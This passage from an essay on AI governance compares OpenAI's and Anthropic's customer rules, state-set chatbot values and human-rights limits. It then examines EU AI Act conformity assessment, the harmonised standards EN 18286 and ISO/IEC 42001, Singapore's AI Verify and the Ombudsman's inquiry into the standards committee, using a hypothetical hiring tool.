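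The rules have two large gaps. The first is that developers can also ask for a perspective, and OpenAI encourages but doesn't require them to follow its consumer promises. A ministry that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore instruct it to present the national view of history, within the worldwide limits and OpenAI's usage policies. The second is the exception for legal compliance. A government that wants ChatGPT to leave something out can pass a law requiring the omission, and OpenAI would then have to comply and post the notice, or withdraw.

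### What Anthropic lets customers change

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Claude is meant to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, but the constitution sets permissions by customer, not by country. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict or adjust its default behaviour, and users can adjust it further within the limits those businesses set. No customer can lift the few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons.

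Businesses also may not turn Claude against its users. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can seek help elsewhere, and should refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against them.

For the hiring tool, that protection depends on the country, because it covers only "illegal" discrimination, and Ireland, Romania and India ban different kinds. It also applies to users, who include a jobseeker talking to the chatbot but not an applicant whose file the tool ranks. The applicant would have to rely on Claude's more general duty to consider other people's interests.

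### The case for values set by the state

If governments don't decide what a chatbot may write about history or religion, companies will. OpenAI writes its own Model Spec and can change it at any time. Romanian voters can remove a government that sets bad rules, but they have no such power over OpenAI's managers. A state that specifies the values also gives companies definite requirements to test against. The Irish company can start testing against China's 31 risks immediately, while it could spend months finding out what "fairness" requires in Cluj.

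The argument from legitimacy works only where people can contest what the government decides. Chinese voters can't remove the party that chose the twelve values, so the argument supports China's rules much less than it would support a law from an elected parliament. The argument also depends on what the government is doing. The American principles apply to the government's own purchases, and a buyer may ask for what it wants, as the Romanian service does in its tender. But suppliers prefer to maintain one model, so terms written for federal agencies could affect the answers everyone else gets.

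The argument from clarity is mistaken because a rule can be unclear even when the number a company must meet is clear. A company knows that it needs 90%, but not whether a joke about a local official harms the national image. If it guesses too strictly, users lose answers they were entitled to. The 5% limit on refusals reduces that danger, but only for subjects on the company's list of questions to answer.

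### The case against, and the human-rights minimum

Critics call such rules censorship. One way to check this charge is to test each rule against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets a state restrict expression only by law and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

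Several of the 31 risks fit that list. Damaging someone's reputation is on it almost word for word. Article 20 goes further and requires states to ban advocacy of ethnic hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Harming the national image does not fit, because a country's image is neither a person's reputation nor national security. The UN committee that oversees the treaty has also said that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration. The company could therefore test for ethnic hatred consistently with the treaty, but if it trained a chatbot to protect the national image, it would be helping to restrict speech that the treaty protects.

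Defenders of state-set values reply that every country restricts some speech. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, and few people think German chatbots should be free to engage in it. They add that China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it, so the treaty doesn't fully bind it. The first point is right, but it shows only that some limits are justified, not that any particular limit is. Germany's ban covers a narrow subject, and a publisher can challenge it before independent courts, which will consider whether it was necessary. The second point concerns China's legal obligations and, like an appeal to culture, gives the Irish company no reason to think the restriction is harmless.

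The American principles raise a milder version of the same worry. A government that calls diversity programmes a dogma, and then asks suppliers to prove their neutrality, may get models that avoid the subject of discrimination. Supporters can reply that the guidance doesn't forbid any answer to the public, permits a partisan judgement if the user can see it, and leaves a supplier free to sell to everyone else. This reply answers the charge of censorship well but is weaker against the charge of pressure, because a supplier that doesn't know how large a gap an agency will tolerate has a reason to guess what the current administration would like.

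## Showing that the requirements are met

A supplier to a US agency hands over a model card, and a chatbot provider in China can produce a score. In Europe, the Irish company will judge for itself whether the hiring tool complies, sign a declaration and keep the paperwork in case an inspector asks for it. How much anyone in Cluj can rely on that declaration depends on what the company had to check before signing it.

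### Who assesses a high-risk system

A high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries it out:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully follows harmonised standards or official specifications; otherwise a notified body |
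| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products. According to the Act's recitals, lawmakers gave these bodies a small role at first because their experience is in product safety and the risks here are different. That is fair, since an engineer who certifies lifts may know little about career gaps. But it means the hiring tool gets no outside check before its first sale unless a customer insists on one.

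In its own assessment, the company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool, and will monitor it, as the documentation describes. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

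### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The company will find this much easier if it has harmonised standards to follow. A standard normally goes through these stages:

1. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to cover particular legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for high-risk AI, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and conformity assessment.
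2. A committee writes a draft. For AI this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its experts join through their national standards bodies.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment through a national body.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses the standard against the law and its own request.
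6. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity then begins, and an inspector who doubts a company that followed the standard has to show what is wrong.

Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and can influence the text, but they neither draft nor vote. In 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, that a dozen officials had reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. After a standard is cited, a national government or the European Parliament can object that it falls short of the law, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

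### EN 18286 as the first worked case

Only one standard, EN 18286, had completed this route by late 2026. It covers quality management systems, the written rules and routines a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

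CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything" and describes it as a clearer way to demonstrate conformity with Article 17.

Article 17 requires, among other things, procedures for testing a system before, during and after development. The draft that went to enquiry in October 2025 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) has a clause headed "Verification and validation". To satisfy a clause like this, the Irish company would write a test plan that names who tests the tool, when, and against which thresholds. Its evidence would be the plan and a signed report showing that somebody carried it out.

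Other clauses in the draft cover management's responsibilities, staff competence, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and complaints. Much of this will be familiar to any company certified to ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, and an annex matches the draft to that standard clause by clause.

The draft describes quality here as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. A company's quality system can therefore be excellent by this definition even if the company has never asked whether jobseekers find its tool good.

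An auditor in Dublin could check a good deal, and still miss what happens in Cluj:

| Subject | What the auditor can check | What can still go wrong in Cluj |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The company set its thresholds before the test and recorded the results | The threshold covers all applicants together and hides the result for disabled people |
| Data | Staff followed the written procedure for choosing data | The procedure leaves out certificates the software can't read |
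| Consultation | The company has a list of people it spoke to, and what they said | Managers heard the objection about caring gaps and overruled it |
| Complaints | Staff answered each complaint on time | The people the tool rejected never learned why, so few complained |

Suppose the tool wrongly excludes 100 qualified people in a year, two of them complain, and the company answers both within ten days. Its log would show a perfect record of handling complaints but would not include the other 98 people.

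The draft does cover people outside the company, since it counts anyone who perceives themselves to be affected by a decision as an interested party. An annex gives guidance on consulting them about fundamental rights, but it is informative, meaning that it adds no requirements. The introduction also notes that country-specific rules can apply. That would remind a careful company to look up Romanian discrimination law, but the company would not learn from it what caseworkers in Cluj think of a two-year gap.

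The standard is still useful. A company that has to record every change can find out which version of the tool ranked the bookkeeper 212th, and a company with a named person in charge of incidents is more likely to hear about her. Aircraft makers and hospitals have good reasons to use quality systems, but they also test the results, such as whether a wing holds. Most tests of that kind have yet to be developed for hiring tools.

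The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, the requirements for the system itself, but quality management is in Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission treats the presumption as available for Article 17 too, but a company that relied on it in court might have to argue that it applies.

### The standards still to come

In July 2026 Luxembourg's standards portal listed most of the others as under development, in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). Adding later news gives this picture:

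| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, sent for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under development in July 2026 |
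| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data | Draft |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 |

Logging, transparency and human oversight now each have a separate part. The first part, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only the automatic records of a system's operation. Those records should let an authority reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. In Cluj, they might show that the office had been using the tool on handwritten forms from warehouse applicants.

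The provider chooses how detailed the records have to be, but the draft ties some duties to the kind of harm. If a harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, even if the person is unaware of it. That would help the bookkeeper, who has no idea the tool misread her file, but someone at the company still has to decide that losing a chance at a job is irreversible.

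The catalogue lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At that pace, the logging standard would take legal effect around the start of September 2027, giving companies about three months before the high-risk duties for hiring begin. The parts on transparency and human oversight, which matter more to applicants, were further behind.

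If the standards come too late or turn out badly, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 the Commission was not planning to do this, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and why the EU did not accept it

A company can now be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in 2023. The company sets up policies, assesses risks and impacts, chooses controls from a list and justifies the ones it leaves out. An outside certifier then audits the management system. The company also proposes which of its activities the certificate will cover, so a customer should check the scope before relying on it.

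The Commission decided that this standard could not serve for Article 17 after finding basic differences in the idea of risk and in the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice often means uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives, but the AI Act addresses the risk of harm. If the Romanian service might cancel its contract, the Irish company faces a risk in ISO's sense, even though cancellation would cause nobody the kind of harm the Act covers. The gap is narrower than this example suggests, because ISO/IEC 42001 also covers effects on individuals and society. Even so, a company could run a respectable ISO system that focused mostly on the business.

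EN 18286 has an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse many of its documents for EN 18286.

### AI Verify's process checks and technical tests

Singapore's AI Verify comes closer to measuring results. IMDA, the regulator behind the red-teaming exercise, launched it in 2022 and released the software as open source the following year. AI Verify covers eleven principles, including transparency, fairness and human oversight. For each principle, a company answers process checks and points to evidence, such as a memo explaining why it chose a particular fairness measure. For fairness, explainability and robustness, the original toolkit also runs technical tests on the model.

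The software could calculate how often the hiring tool selects qualified applicants from each group, if someone supplied each applicant's group and a judgment of whether they were qualified. It also includes a decision tree to help users choose among fairness measures. The original toolkit suits models that sort or score structured data. If the Irish company used a large language model, it would need a different tool, such as IMDA's Project Moonshot.

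AI Verify has no pass mark, and the company runs it on its own premises. The company could report a success rate of 92% for one community and 70% for another and still have completed the exercise correctly. Even so, such a report would be more useful to the Romanian service than what it would get under EN 18286, because the service could object to the 70% figure.

### How far one country accepts another's evidence

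ISO certificates are the most readily accepted across borders, because the national bodies that supervise certifiers have arrangements to recognise one another's work. The firm in Pune would probably accept a certificate from a Dublin auditor, though no law requires it to ask for one.

Legal recognition is much rarer. The EU has agreements with several countries to accept each other's assessments of particular products, such as machinery, but none covers hiring software. Article 39 of the AI Act would let assessors in a partner country act as notified bodies, but that wouldn't affect the hiring tool, which doesn't need one.

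Governments have more often published crosswalks, which are tables showing where two frameworks overlap. NIST and IMDA published one for their frameworks in 2023. A crosswalk saves a compliance officer some work, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept results obtained under the other framework. The Irish company could include an AI Verify report in its technical documentation, and a Romanian inspector might find it persuasive, but the report would not create a presumption of conformity.

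Shared standards may help more in the long run. European standards bodies prefer to build on international standards where these fit the law, and the draft European standard on logging refers to a European adoption of an international logging standard. A company that had used the international standard in India would already have done part of the work required in Europe.

Even if one country fully recognises another's evidence, that evidence still covers only what was tested. If Romania accepted a Singaporean fairness report without question, the report would still describe only how the tool treated the applicants in the test, who might all have been Singaporean.

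### How few requirements set a measured threshold

The main requirements that apply to the hiring tool and its chatbot, or that someone could ask the company to follow, divide up like this:

| What the requirement asks for | Examples | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure | Risk management and quality management under the AI Act; trained human overseers; IEEE 7000; HUDERIA; ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence that people followed the steps |
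| A document | The technical documentation; the fundamental rights impact assessment; New York's published ratios; the model card that US agencies request | A complete document |
| A measured result with an official threshold | China's limits on risky answers and refusals; the US four-fifths guideline | A number on the right side of the line |

Only two of the eleven examples have an official threshold. One is the four-fifths guideline, which the responsible US agency has voted to rescind. The other is China's limits, which cover, among other things, whether a chatbot harms the national image.

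Several other requirements involve measurement but set no official threshold. They include New York's ratios, providers' own tests under the AI Act, and the accuracy figures that providers must put in their instructions.

It would be wrong to blame this on the cost of measuring. Suppose the Romanian service's contract lets the tool overlook a certificate in at most 2% of files. An auditor draws files at random from those with certificates, and finds no mistakes. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 2%, the auditor needs *n* files, where:

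0.98^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 149

Checking 149 files at five minutes each takes about twelve and a half hours. Fifty faultless files would rule out only error rates above 5.8%. Even a decent tool would probably fail the test, since one that missed 1% of certificates would get through 149 files without a mistake only 22% of the time. A fairer test would use more files and allow a few errors. It would still cost less than most audits of a quality system, although the service would have to repeat it for each group it cared about.

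A better explanation is that people can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about the result. A trade union and a software company can both accept that providers must set thresholds before testing. They would find it much harder to agree on whether the threshold should be 1% or 5%, which groups it should apply to, and who counts as qualified. A single threshold would also have to suit both Cluj and Dublin, where the applicants differ.

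The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards may add to the difficulty. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. A clause that allowed hiring tools to overlook 2% of certificates would meet the first requirement, but it would arguably interpret the word "acceptable" in Article 9. Drafters who want to avoid that objection will tell the provider to choose a figure and write it down.

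Under the same checklist, standards should preferably set requirements for the product rather than for a company's competence or resources. The first AI standard to be cited is mainly about the company, and its enquiry draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". The Commission had little reason to object, because Article 17 itself requires a management system. But the EU has therefore begun with the standard that least directly affects what happens to applicants.

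### Who sits on the committee

The experts of JTC 21 decide whether a standard will contain a number, and the public can't easily find out who they work for. The committee's list of members leaves out their employers. When participants use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, a code of conduct forbids them to reveal who else attended or whom those people represented. On the standards bodies' platform, even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

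Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominate the work. In a January 2025 report, it had counted more than half of the members as working for companies or consultancies. The Commission replied that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia.

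Both counts could be roughly right. The questionnaire relied on experts' own descriptions of the interests they represent, and someone who ticks "independent" may earn a living advising software companies. That is presumably why the complaint asked for consultants to name their clients. The number of experts also doesn't measure influence, since a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while a small charity's only expert may have to choose between two held at the same time.

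Some of the less wealthy participants do hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. ANEC, the consumers' organisation, has experts in every working group and had contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU helps to pay for this with grants that average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, but those sums cover work on standards of every kind.

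A group of jobseekers from Cluj could apply through Romania's national standards body or comment during an enquiry. They would need to know about the enquiry and find someone willing to read a technical draft without pay.

### The faster procedure of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the drafts were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. The *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. The standards bodies could also publish a standard without the formal vote if the public enquiry went well.

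CEN-CENELEC defend the measures as temporary and point out that the enquiry stays open to everyone. They also had a strong practical argument, because companies would soon have had to obey a law without the standards meant to explain it.

People who object late lose out when the standards bodies skip the vote, because the bodies then leave comments from the enquiry until the next version, which they start work on after publication. Jobseekers could therefore correctly point out a serious flaw in the draft on bias and still see the draft published and used with that flaw. The small group also favours people who could already afford to take part. EN 18286 did go to a formal vote, which closed in June 2026, so its approval doesn't show how well skipping the vote works.

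The standards bodies had less reason to hurry after the high-risk rules were postponed in July 2026. With sixteen extra months for systems like the hiring tool, they could restore the vote for the drafts on risk management and bias, where a mistake would be hardest to correct later.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry that September with a list of questions and a request to inspect documents.

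The dispute depended partly on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in a case about a Dublin building damaged by stone containing pyrite, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024 it held that the public's interest in access to such standards overrides the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a standard once it has cited it, and this should now apply to EN 18286. It argued that drafts and minutes are different, because they have no legal effect and disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' business.

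In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to push the bodies towards more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance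 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

The finding seems reasonable as a verdict on the Commission, since it had turned down ISO/IEC 42001 and sent the drafters back to work. But it does not refute the complainant's main point. The Commission argued that its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs, but publishing the name of each expert's employer would exclude nobody. And if the draft on bias becomes law with its phrase about bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", an applicant will not be able to read the discussion in which someone proposed that phrase.

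### Whether a technical committee should make these choices

Critics make a broader objection, which keeping better minutes wouldn't resolve. They argue that how often a hiring tool may wrongly reject disabled applicants is a question about what people owe one another, and that engineers have no special authority to decide it and voters can't remove them.

Supporters of the system reply that Parliament and the national governments have already made the political choices, and the committee only fills in technical detail. This argument is convincing for the format of a log file but weak for "acceptable" risk, because the legislature left that word undefined and whoever defines it is making a political choice.

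They also say that standards are voluntary and that elected bodies keep control. A company may ignore a standard, but it then loses the presumption of conformity, so few will. The controls exist but do little to limit how standards interpret open terms. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the text follows the law and the proper procedure. Parliament can object only that a standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements. If the law sets no limit on wrongful rejections, Parliament can't object to a standard for lacking one.

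The better reply is that the committee has mostly avoided these choices. EN 18286 doesn't determine what is fair in Cluj, and the draft on risk management lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. So the critics are partly blaming the wrong people. The engineers of JTC 21 at least have to persuade consumer groups and trade unions, while the managers in Dublin who will choose the 2% don't have to persuade anybody until a customer or an inspector asks.

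If the Commission set the limit on errors through common specifications, the decision would rest with officials who answer to Parliament, but they would have the same trouble finding one number for every use and every country. A more promising approach would be for the committee to decide how providers measure and report errors, for each group and each place of sale, and for a legislature or a public customer to set the limit. The Romanian service could then compare two companies' error figures for Hungarian speakers and reject both if neither met its limit.
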